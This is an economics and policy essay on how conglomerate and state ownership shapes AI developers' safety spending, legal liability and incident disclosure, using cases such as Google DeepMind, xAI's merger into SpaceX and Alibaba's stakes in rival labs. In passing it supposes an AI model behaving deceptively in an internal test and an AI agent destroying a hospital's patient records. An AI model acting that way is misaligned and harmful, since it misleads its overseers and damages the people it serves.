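Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $800 million, so the precaution saves it $8 million on average, and an independent developer would not buy it. If the accident would also cost the parent's other brands $700 million, the average saving rises to $15 million, and the parent would buy it. But if the parent could earn a 60% return by putting the $10 million into its cloud business instead, it would need a saving of at least $16 million and would refuse.

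Wealth helps because a parent with more cash than good projects has a low *r*. An independent developer that is short of money has a high *r* because it must give up something urgent to pay for a test. But even a very rich company can run short of chips, and then every safety test displaces a product or a training run.

A rich parent may pay generously for safety research and still refuse to delay a release until the results are in, because the delay can also reduce income from its other businesses. If waiting a month would cost a developer $5 million on its own, and would cost the parent's search engine and cloud service another $50 million, the group loses eleven times as much as the developer would alone.

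The condition includes harm to outsiders only if it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or punishment by a regulator. Limited liability may also protect the parent from a subsidiary's debts, though not from damage to a shared brand.

### Google's caution and DeepMind's independence

Google shows how a parent's reputation can delay a release. It announced a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. This corresponds to a large *R* in the condition above.

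Within two months Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. An advertisement for it contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors probably sold partly because they feared that Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, would take Google's customers. They may have been punishing Google for slowness as well as for the mistake. Google's search business had made it cautious, but gave it a reason to hurry once a competitor threatened that business.

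DeepMind's founders had tried to limit Google's power over their work. Google bought the London lab in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the founders obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. They later sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks after several years.

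DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares and supplied the lab's chips. DeepMind's British company lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt in that year's accounts. In 2020 the company reported a profit of about £44 million, but its £826 million of revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet could have turned the profit into a loss by paying less, so the profit is not evidence that the lab could have survived alone.

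DeepMind has since moved closer to Google's products. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. The team behind the Gemini chatbot app joined in 2024. In 2025 the lab's technology chief also became Google's chief AI architect, responsible for bringing its models into products faster.

DeepMind has internal councils that review risks, and it has published a safety framework since 2024, but none of the councils is known to have the power to overrule Alphabet. Safeguards that depend on the parent can disappear when the parent reorganizes or changes policy. In 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health work, and its panel of outside reviewers was closed. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, so the founders' original condition did not bind the parent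 permanently.

An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have been safer. It would have needed billions from other investors, who might have pressed just as hard for products. Nonprofit control did not protect OpenAI's superalignment team. Google's money supported years of research with no obvious product, and Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could easily afford more such research.

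### xAI's move into SpaceX

Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI. The merger took effect on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. xAI had absorbed the social network X in March 2025.

Money was already moving between Musk's companies before the merger. SpaceX reportedly agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI in 2025, and Tesla announced an investment of the same size in January 2026. The merger reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company.

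SpaceX's owners thereby took on large losses. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX, including the AI business, had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported, and its only profitable unit was Starlink, the satellite internet service.

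This resembles propping, but it could also be winner-picking if Musk is right about the future value of AI. Most of the new money has gone into AI equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $7.72 billion (76%) of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending, and the company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion. A parent spending this quickly has a high *r*, so the usual argument that a rich owner can afford safety applies much less to SpaceX than to Alphabet.

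SpaceX can also rent out its chips, which is an unusually visible alternative to using them for safety tests. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Over three months, that is more than four times the combined first-quarter revenue of X and xAI, which was $818 million. If SpaceX took back 1% of this capacity for safety tests, it would lose about $150 million a year in rent, assuming that the payment fell in proportion. Managers can measure that loss more easily than the benefit of the tests, which is uncertain.

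The budget politics that Scharfstein and Stein describe probably matter less here, because Musk does not need to win the cooperation of division heads. He controls SpaceX through a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect most of the board. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its governance rules, and SpaceX planned to use those exemptions. Safety spending at xAI therefore depends heavily on Musk's priorities, as it did before the merger.

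Public shareholders can still ask questions. SOC Investment Group, an investor organization, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after many employees left, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group suggested that the departures might have lowered the value of xAI's assets. That concern was financial, but a lab that loses many employees may also lose the people who understand its safeguards.

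Special committees of directors can represent separate shareholders when companies in the same group negotiate a deal. Tesla and SpaceX each had one when they discussed a merger in the fall of 2026. The companies ended the talks on December 7 after the committees failed to agree on a price (Berkowitz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). Musk had said that he could not take part because of his conflict of interest. Such committees can limit tunnelling between companies, but their duty is to get a fair price for shareholders, not to protect people whom an AI model might harm.

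### Alibaba's stakes in its rivals

Alibaba has invested in several companies that compete with its Qwen models, including Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its largest known early investment was in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company, a share that later funding rounds have changed. Part of the investment was reportedly in credits for Alibaba's cloud service.

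Computing credits cost the investor less than cash. If Alibaba can supply $50 million of computing for $30 million, an investment of $50 million in cash and $50 million in credits costs it $80 million. Credits also limit what the lab can buy. Moonshot could use them to run safety tests on its models, but not to pay the researchers who design the tests or an outside company to check the results. The credits make computing less scarce for the lab, so testing takes less computing away from other work, as long as the credits last until the next training run.

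A company that owns part of a rival has slightly less reason to race it. If Qwen took $100 million of profit from Moonshot while Alibaba owned 36% of Moonshot, Alibaba would gain only $64 million overall, because its stake would lose $36 million. But Alibaba's cloud business earns more when all these labs train larger models and attract more users, so a delay at any of them could reduce its sales.

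Alibaba could use its position as shareholder and supplier to demand better security or testing, though it is not known to have done so. The labs have a reason to withhold detailed test results from Alibaba, because it is a competitor and could learn from them what the labs' models can do. An investor with no models of its own would find it easier to ask for them.

### Safety staff and computing power

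The public figures on safety work are too few to compare owners properly. The table includes OpenAI for comparison because it once made the most specific promise about computing power.

| Developer | Public figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its main team for the safety of very advanced AI grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024 | The team's share of all staff and chips |
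| xAI | Two or three people on the safety team for most of 2025 | How many others did safety work, and what changed after the merger |
| OpenAI | In 2023 it promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years | How much computing went to safety work elsewhere in the company |
| Alibaba, Samsung, LG and Naver | None known | Almost everything |

Researchers at Google DeepMind published their own team's growth rates, which together mean that it nearly doubled. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's team never received the promised computing power. The xAI figure comes from a Washington Post report in February 2026. The xAI team was already tiny before SpaceX bought the company, so conglomerate ownership did not cause its small size.

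Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. One developer may count the people who stop its chatbot from swearing as safety staff, while another counts only those who study catastrophic risks. A large team may also have no say over releases. In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Some may have kept working on safety, but under managers with product deadlines.

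Nobody can observe how much Google DeepMind would have spent on safety as an independent company. xAI could provide a better comparison, because it has belonged to a conglomerate only since its merger with SpaceX in February 2026. The comparison would require spending figures from before and after the merger that use the same definition of safety work, and SpaceX has little reason to publish them.

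### When a shared reputation leads to caution or silence

A shared reputation gives a parent company a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide them. Suppose a failure, if reported honestly, would cost the developer $100 million and the parent's other businesses another $400 million. Suppose also that a failed cover-up would double these losses, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the failure. Hiding it would then cost the group $200 million on average, compared with $500 million for reporting it, a saving of $300 million. An independent developer would save only $60 million. If the cover-up itself cost $80 million, for example in payments to those who know about the failure, only the group would gain from it.

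With a 60% chance of discovery, concealing the failure would cost the group $600 million on average, more than disclosing it. The larger reputation gives the group more to lose in both cases, but the chance of discovery determines whether the group discloses or conceals. That chance also affects prevention, because a parent that expects to keep a failure secret has less to gain from avoiding it.

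Shared reputation should therefore make conglomerates careful about failures that users can see, such as offensive answers from a chatbot. Its effect is more worrying for failures that only employees can detect, such as a model that behaves deceptively in an internal test. Outside testers and protection for employees who report problems would make these failures more likely to be discovered, which would give conglomerates with famous brands more reason to prevent them.

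A shared name ties the reputations of businesses more closely together. xAI officially became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), so customers can more easily associate its chatbot with SpaceX's rockets and satellites. An accident at Moonshot, which doesn't share Alibaba's name, would harm Alibaba's reputation much less, even if Alibaba lost money on its Moonshot shares.

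Regulators can also make one business in a group bear the consequences of another's failures. In its filing, SpaceX warned that inquiries into sexualized images made with its AI products could lead to a "loss of access to certain markets". It was unclear whether this meant only xAI or all of SpaceX, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX would have a much stronger reason to prevent failures at xAI if governments could respond by restricting Starlink, the only profitable part of the company. If they could restrict only the chatbot, the potential loss would be small compared with what SpaceX spends on AI.

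### Predictions for safety investment

In a financial downturn, a developer owned by a profitable conglomerate will probably cut safety research less than an independent developer with similar models (low confidence, around 65%). The parent can cover the developer's losses with profits from its other businesses, and it has brands to protect. Evidence from Indian business groups gives some reason for doubt, because those groups seem to help member companies mainly when they are close to failure. The prediction does not apply to a parent like SpaceX, whose AI spending is the main drain on its cash, and it could be wrong for any parent if chips rather than money were scarce.

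The same developer will probably be no more willing than an independent one to delay an important release for safety reasons (moderate confidence, around 70%), because a delay also holds back the parent's other products. Google's caution with chatbots ended quickly once ChatGPT threatened its search business. A parent whose main business depended on regulators' goodwill might behave differently. It would be good evidence against this prediction if conglomerates repeatedly postponed major models over test results while independent competitors with similar results released theirs.

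## Liability of parent companies and states for harm by their AI developers

A scandal at an AI developer can hurt its parent company through their shared reputation. In a lawsuit, however, a court decides which legal entity caused the harm, and the victims can usually collect only from that entity's assets.

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested in it, but creditors and victims normally cannot claim the owners' other property. The rule lets people invest in businesses they do not manage. It also protects parent companies, even though they often manage the businesses they own.

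### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay fully for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a judgment of $100,000 than from one of $30,000. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *A* the company's assets. If the company cares only about its average costs, then:

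- society's total cost: x + p(x) × L
- the company's own cost: x + p(x) × (L or A, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI developer $0.5 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.4%. It prevents $0.6 billion of harm on average, so it is worth buying. Whether anyone buys it depends on who would have to pay for the harm.

| Who decides | Most it could have to pay | Average saving from the measure | Buys it? |
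|---|---|---|---|
| A parent that must pay for all the harm | $100 billion | $0.6 billion | Yes |
| A separate subsidiary with $10 billion in assets | $10 billion | $0.06 billion | No |
| An owner with legal immunity | Nothing | Nothing | No |

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under that rule, the measure pays for itself only if the company has at least $83 billion to lose. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so buying the measure removes its entire 1% risk of a judgment, and the threshold falls to $50 billion. Shavell concludes that the problem is milder under negligence for this reason.

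That advantage depends on courts knowing what counts as proper care. They have long experience with car brakes but very little with tests for deceptive AI models. A developer cannot be sure that a particular test would protect it in court, and victims may be unable to prove that it skipped one.

Judgment-proof companies also take on too many dangerous projects. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. They have little reason to buy insurance, too. If a person with $30,000 could cause a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

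### Moving dangerous work into small companies

A company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by handing its most dangerous work to a smaller one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that the incentive to do this is greatest when damages are large and appear long after the cause. A worker who breathes in toxic dust may fall ill decades later, after a small employer has closed and paid out its profits.

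The economists Ringleb and Wiggins studied how quickly small companies entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. This evidence is indirect, because a new small company may have nothing to do with a larger one's wish to avoid lawsuits.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared US states over time and found more mixed results. After accounting for pollution's influence on a state's choice of law, it found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

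A developer that trains leading AI models needs too much money to be a tiny company, but it can still use this strategy by renting its chips from its parent and owning little that victims could seize. A group could also keep training in a rich company and have a poor one run the agents that act on customers' computers. The long delay that Ringleb and Wiggins describe would apply to stolen model weights, because criminals could still use them years after the theft.

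### The Bestfoods ruling

The best evidence on parent companies comes from American pollution law. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parents more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs.

The Superfund law of 1980 lets the US Environmental Protection Agency make the owners or operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. An average cleanup costs $43 million, and some claims have exceeded $1 billion. If a subsidiary could not pay, the agency could try to recover the money from its parent, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it could have. Courts elsewhere held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

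In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court rejected broader tests for parent company liability and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting general policies was not enough to make the parent liable as an operator.

The ruling changed the law for about half the plants in the data and left it much the same for the rest. Akey and Appel could therefore compare changes in the two groups, as Hausman did with the reactors that utilities sold and those they kept.

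The data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main estimates compare plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals, so a parent's general decline or a new rule on one chemical should not distort the results.

Toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the other plants. Plants without a parent showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is unlikely to be the cause. Ground pollution is zero in about 85% of the records, and the estimate combines plants that polluted more with plants that started to pollute, so it should not be read as the increase at a typical plant.

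Akey and Appel found that the plants' output and employment hardly changed, so higher production did not explain the increase in pollution. The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing their production process, for example with better equipment. Such changes appeared in only about 5% of records to begin with, so the drop was less than one percentage point. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, did not decline.

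The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak credit scores, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The increase was also larger when the parent was close to financial distress. Investors seem to have recognized that the case mattered for parent companies, since shares in the parents with more affected plants rose by about 1% relative to those of other parents after the Supreme Court heard the arguments.

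An effect of 5% to 9% is modest, but other laws still restricted how these plants handled waste. AI developers face fewer binding rules, so liability could affect them more. But the plants' managers knew that the government regularly made polluters pay, while AI developers have much less reason to expect a judgment that would bankrupt them.

### How AI developers' owners are exposed

An AI division has no separate legal existence, so its parent is the defendant. Google offers the Gemini models to the public, and a successful claim against Google could reach the income from its search business. Alphabet's position is therefore similar to that of the parent in the table that must pay for all the harm. This gives Alphabet a reason for caution that a smaller developer lacks, regardless of how much it values its reputation.

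A parent that keeps its developer in a separate company, as LG does, normally risks only the value of that company. A minority investor risks even less. An investor with 30% of the subsidiary in the example could lose at most $3 billion. The safety measure would save that investor $18 million on average, but the investor's share of the cost would be $150 million, so it would have no financial reason to ask for the measure.

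Investors in AI developers often also sell products or services that use the developers' models, which exposes them to further liability. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, and Amazon supplies Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Victims could sue either company over what it sold, even though owning shares alone would not make it liable.

A parent can also become liable for its own conduct. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue Vedanta, a London-based mining company, over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court pointed to published statements in which Vedanta took responsibility for environmental standards across the group. A parent that writes a safety framework for its AI subsidiary and then fails to enforce it could face a similar claim in England. Such rulings give parents a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less and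 leave safety to the subsidiary.

### Courts and bills in late 2026

No court is known to have ordered a parent company to pay for harm caused by its subsidiary's AI model. The closest case involved Google and its business partner Character.AI, a chatbot company whose technology Google had licensed and whose founders it had hired. The mother of a Florida teenager who had died by suicide sued both companies in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against both to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

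In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). They are suing under consumer-protection law, and OpenAI has no parent company from which they could collect.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers liable, none of which had become law by early December. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that victims could sue over defects as they can with a toy car, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). A company that deploys someone else's model could ask a court to dismiss the case against it, but only if the developer is available and solvent, according to *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for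 AI systems* (Mondaq). This would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that could not pay for an accident.

Another Senate proposal would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Under joint liability, a victim can usually collect the full amount from whichever company can pay. An investor such as Microsoft could therefore be liable if it also deploys the model, but an owner that only holds shares would not be.

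Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, such as people who never used the model, to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A September Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies but overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If the override also blocked ordinary negligence suits in state courts, victims could have fewer claims than before.

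The SAFE AI Act would let the government fine developers for violations and stop dangerous models in an emergency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two rival bills, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Fines for breaking safety rules work better than damages for developers that couldn't afford to pay damages for a disaster, because a developer can pay a fine before a disaster bankrupts it.

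Some proposals would instead reduce developers' liability. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. With full immunity, the measure in the example would save even the richest parent company nothing, so the audits would have to be good enough to replace the lost incentive.

The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, put on the market after December 9, 2026. If the developer is outside the EU, victims can also claim compensation from the importer or the developer's European representative. Like the provisions of the American bills described so far, these rules place liability on the companies that make and supply AI, not on their shareholders.

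### When the owner is a foreign state

Under sovereign immunity, a country's courts do not normally hear lawsuits against a foreign state. American law extends this protection to foreign public bodies and to companies in which a foreign state directly holds most of the shares. The Supreme Court decided in 2003 that shares held through another company do not count. China Telecom's AI unit would therefore probably not qualify on the basis of ownership, while Sber probably would. Humain's position depends on whether a court treats the Public Investment Fund as part of the Saudi state or as a separate company.

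State immunity has an exception for commercial activity. To decide whether an activity is commercial, American courts look at what the state did, not why. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Argentina's issuing of bonds, which it later failed to pay on time, was commercial because private companies issue bonds too. The activity must also have a sufficient connection to the United States, such as a direct effect there. In 2025 a US appeals court let a suit against Sber proceed under this exception. The family of a passenger killed on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 accused the bank of transferring money to the separatists blamed for shooting down the plane.

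If Humain sold an AI agent to a hospital group in Texas and the agent destroyed patients' records, a claim of sovereign immunity would probably fail because selling software is commercial and the harm would have occurred in Texas.

The result is harder to predict if a criminal used one of TII's free Falcon models to attack the same hospital. Private companies also publish free models, which suggests that publishing one is a commercial activity. But TII could argue that it was doing public research, and that the effect in Texas was indirect because the criminal chose to attack. If a foreign intelligence service used a model for the attack, the victims would probably lose. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a suit by an American who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad.

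Even if the hospital won its case against Humain, it would have trouble collecting from Saudi Arabia. American courts presume that a state and its companies are legally separate, so the hospital could claim Humain's property but not the kingdom's. Much of Humain's property is in Saudi Arabia, where the hospital would need Saudi courts' help to collect it. For commercial harm, limited liability may therefore protect a state owner more reliably than sovereign immunity.

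A government can also limit lawsuits against itself in its own courts. The United States allows some negligence suits, but not strict liability, punitive damages or claims over decisions that involve policy judgment. If Congress turned OpenAI into a public agency, as Schneier and Sanders propose, the policy judgment exclusion might cover a decision to release a model despite a worrying test, though Congress could write different rules for the agency. A 5% government stake would not give OpenAI any immunity.

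Even without the threat of a lawsuit, a state may want to protect its own citizens, since they vote, pay taxes and use public hospitals. It has much less reason to prevent harm to foreigners. Even if the state had to pay damages, the developer's managers could escape the consequences under a soft budget constraint, where the state covers the firm's losses.

### Harm beyond any owner's assets

Damages for the worst harms that people fear from AI would exceed the wealth of any company and of most states. If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed most of the victims, nobody would pay damages. Liability therefore seems least useful for preventing the most severe disasters.

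The incentive to take precautions weakens gradually as the possible harm exceeds what the liable company can lose. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.06 percentage points, which prevents $6 billion of harm on average. A parent with $1 trillion to lose would save $0.6 billion on average, while a subsidiary with $10 billion would save only $6 million. The parent would buy the measure for $0.5 billion but not for $2 billion, even though society would gain at either price. Liability can therefore lead a rich parent to buy cheap precautions against a catastrophe, but not all the worthwhile ones. Many precautions, such as securing model weights, also prevent smaller harms that the parent could pay for in full, which strengthens its incentive to take them.

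Shavell also discusses compulsory insurance, which improves safety only if insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they cannot, full insurance could make the company less careful, since it would no longer risk its own assets. Much of AI safety is hard to observe, and no insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that a minimum asset requirement may wrongly exclude companies with few assets from an activity. In AI, it would favor conglomerates over independent developers.

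Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. If a careless practice has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.001% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the risk of disaster adds $100 million to the expected harm. To charge the developer for that risk, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. That is 100 times the actual harm, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

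Safety regulation and criminal penalties do not depend on a company's ability to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell considers neither a complete solution, because regulators may not know which precautions to require and imprisonment is costly. But for a harm that no owner could pay for, rules that apply before release protect the public better than the threat of a lawsuit.

### Predictions for safety investment

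A developer that is a division of a rich parent will probably spend more on preventing very costly accidents than a separate subsidiary with similar models but few assets (low confidence, around 60%). The Bestfoods evidence supports this, but the effect was modest, and courts have not yet established that AI developers will have to pay for large harms. The expected difference would disappear if the parent guaranteed its subsidiary's debts to victims.

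If the United States adopts strict liability for AI developers without extending it to their owners, some conglomerates will probably move their riskiest AI work into separate companies (low confidence, around 60%). The need to share chips, staff and data may make separation too expensive. Liability for deployers would also make separation less attractive, since the parent usually wants to sell the resulting products itself.

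Sovereign immunity will probably make little difference to how much a state-owned developer spends on the safety of products it sells abroad (around 70% confidence), because the exception for commercial activity would usually apply. Immunity matters more for free models and for military or intelligence uses. If a foreign court granted a state-owned developer immunity from claims over a paid AI service, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

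## How conglomerates disclose incidents and deal with regulators

A conglomerate may find it easier than an independent developer to keep a failure quiet, because money, data and staff move between businesses that outsiders see only in part. Victims cannot sue over a failure they never hear about. A conglomerate may also have more influence over the officials who respond. Much of the research on concealment and influence comes from South Korea, where large family groups dominate the economy.

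### What group accounts can hide

Managers can raise or lower reported profit without changing what a company does, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Economists look for this in accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash that its business brings in. They estimate how large the difference should be for a company with similar sales and assets, and treat the rest as the managers' choice:

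discretionary accruals = profit − operating cash flow − expected accruals

If a company reports a profit of $100 million but takes in only $60 million in cash, and its sales and equipment account for $25 million of the $40 million gap, the remaining $15 million is discretionary.

Kim and Yi (2006), in *Ownership Structure, Business Group Affiliation, Listing Status, and Earnings Management*, studied a large sample of listed and unlisted Korean companies. Discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment, were larger in group companies by 0.8% of assets, whether they raised or lowered profit. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is another $80 million a year. The adjustments also grew with the gap between the controlling owner's control rights and cash-flow rights, by an estimated 1.3% of assets for each 1% increase in the gap. At that rate, a gap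 of 20 percentage points would produce adjustments worth 26% of assets, which is hard to believe, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Kim and Yi conclude that controlling owners with a large gap use the accounts to hide their behavior and avoid punishment.

Listed companies adjusted their profits more than unlisted ones, by 1.2% of assets. The stock market listing DeepSeek is preparing could therefore give it a new reason to make its accounts look good.

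The Korean evidence is mixed. Hong, Kim and Park (2015), in *The Differential Choice Of Chaebol In Earnings Management*, linked chaebol ownership to smaller discretionary accruals but found no clear difference in "real" earnings management, in which managers change what the company does, such as postponing research to raise this year's profit. Real earnings management is closer to a safety problem, because an AI developer that postpones a test also saves money without breaking any accounting rule.

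Unlisted companies make groups harder to understand. *What Determines the Ownership Structure of Business Conglomerates* used shareholding data from 46 chaebol between 1997 and 2002, and found a significantly larger gap between the controlling families' votes and their claim to profits than earlier studies, which covered only listed companies. LG's main AI lab belongs to an unlisted LG company. Alphabet is listed, but it reports the cost of developing its Gemini models together with other central expenses, so investors cannot see what Google DeepMind spends.

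These studies are only indirect evidence about incidents. A finance department may smooth a group's profits while its security team promptly reports every breach.

### Leniency toward Korean business groups

Korean courts have treated managers from large groups more leniently than others. Lee (2016), in *Too Big to Jail?*, examined 84 indictments and 78 convictions for embezzlement or breach of duty at listed companies between 2004 and 2008. Managers from large groups were much less likely to go to prison. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, reports that 19 of 50 managers charged at other listed companies went to prison.

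Investors and boards were also lenient toward the large groups. Companies outside these groups lost a quarter of their market value on average after news of an accusation, and three-quarters of their convicted managers eventually lost their posts. Lee found neither effect in the large groups.

Choi, Kang and Lee (2018) found in *What Constitutes "Too Big to Jail?"* that defendants from chaebol received 9.9% more suspended sentences, which keep a convict out of prison, and prison terms that were 19 months shorter. Better lawyers did not explain the difference. Global Anticorruption Blog's *South Korea's Moment for Chaebol Reform is Now* (2020) describes a typical outcome, a three-year sentence suspended for five years, which Koreans call the "three-five" rule.

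South Korean presidents have often pardoned convicted chaebol executives. The Los Angeles Times (2017), citing a study in a Korean journal, reported that such pardons had been common for two decades. Samsung's Lee Jae-yong spent about 18 months in prison for bribery and received a pardon in 2022. The government said it wanted his help in an economic crisis.

The court figures could overstate or understate the leniency, because prosecutors choose whom to charge. If they charge chaebol managers only when the evidence is overwhelming, equal treatment would mean harsher sentences for those managers than for other defendants, so the bias is larger than it appears. The bias is smaller than it appears if public anger pushes prosecutors to bring weak cases against famous families.

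Choi and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. The first is that judges seem to accept the defense that an illegal transfer between group companies served the whole group rather than the manager personally. This has little relevance to AI safety, because a developer whose model harms outsiders can hardly use that defense. The second is size, since the leniency was greatest for the ten largest groups. Size could matter just as much to a regulator deciding whether to suspend an AI model.

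### Economic weight, lobbying and other businesses

Officials are reluctant to punish a conglomerate that is important to the economy, because they fear losing jobs, exports and investment. Its lobbying can also make them reluctant. A company with interests in phones, advertising and data centers already meets officials who deal with tax, trade and energy, and it can offer concessions on one subject in exchange for help on another.

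A conglomerate's other businesses also give regulators more ways to put pressure on it. Let *q* be the chance that a regulator acts against a violation, *F* the loss this would cause the AI business, and *B* the loss to the parent's other businesses. The company gains from obeying a rule if:

cost of obeying < q × (F + B)

Suppose obeying costs $200 million and *F*, the loss from being punished, is $500 million. An independent developer that faces a 50% chance of punishment expects to lose $250 million by disobeying, so it obeys. If a conglomerate's economic weight and lobbying reduce that chance to 20%, it expects to lose only $100 million, so it disobeys. It would obey only if the regulator could also threaten its other businesses with a loss of more than $500 million.

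Fines based on total revenue automatically put a conglomerate's income from its other businesses at risk. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion, far more than if the fine were based on Gemini's revenue alone. An independent developer with revenue of $10 billion would face a maximum fine of $300 million.

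Regulators can also collect fines more easily from a company with local property. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that fines on foreign websites without British assets are hard to recover (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom cannot ask a court to restrict a site's business just because its owner has not paid. A small foreign developer might ignore such a fine, but Google has offices, staff and customers in Britain.

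### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in testing them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that the omission also appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023.

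Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that the release was "experimental", but the company had already offered the model to all its free users, according to TIME. Google published a short model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model, 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added a 17-page document on its tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

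Google later confirmed that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model only after its release. The results could help improve the model but could not influence the decision to release it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, argues in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google plainly broke its word when it would not tell reporters whether governments had taken part in testing.

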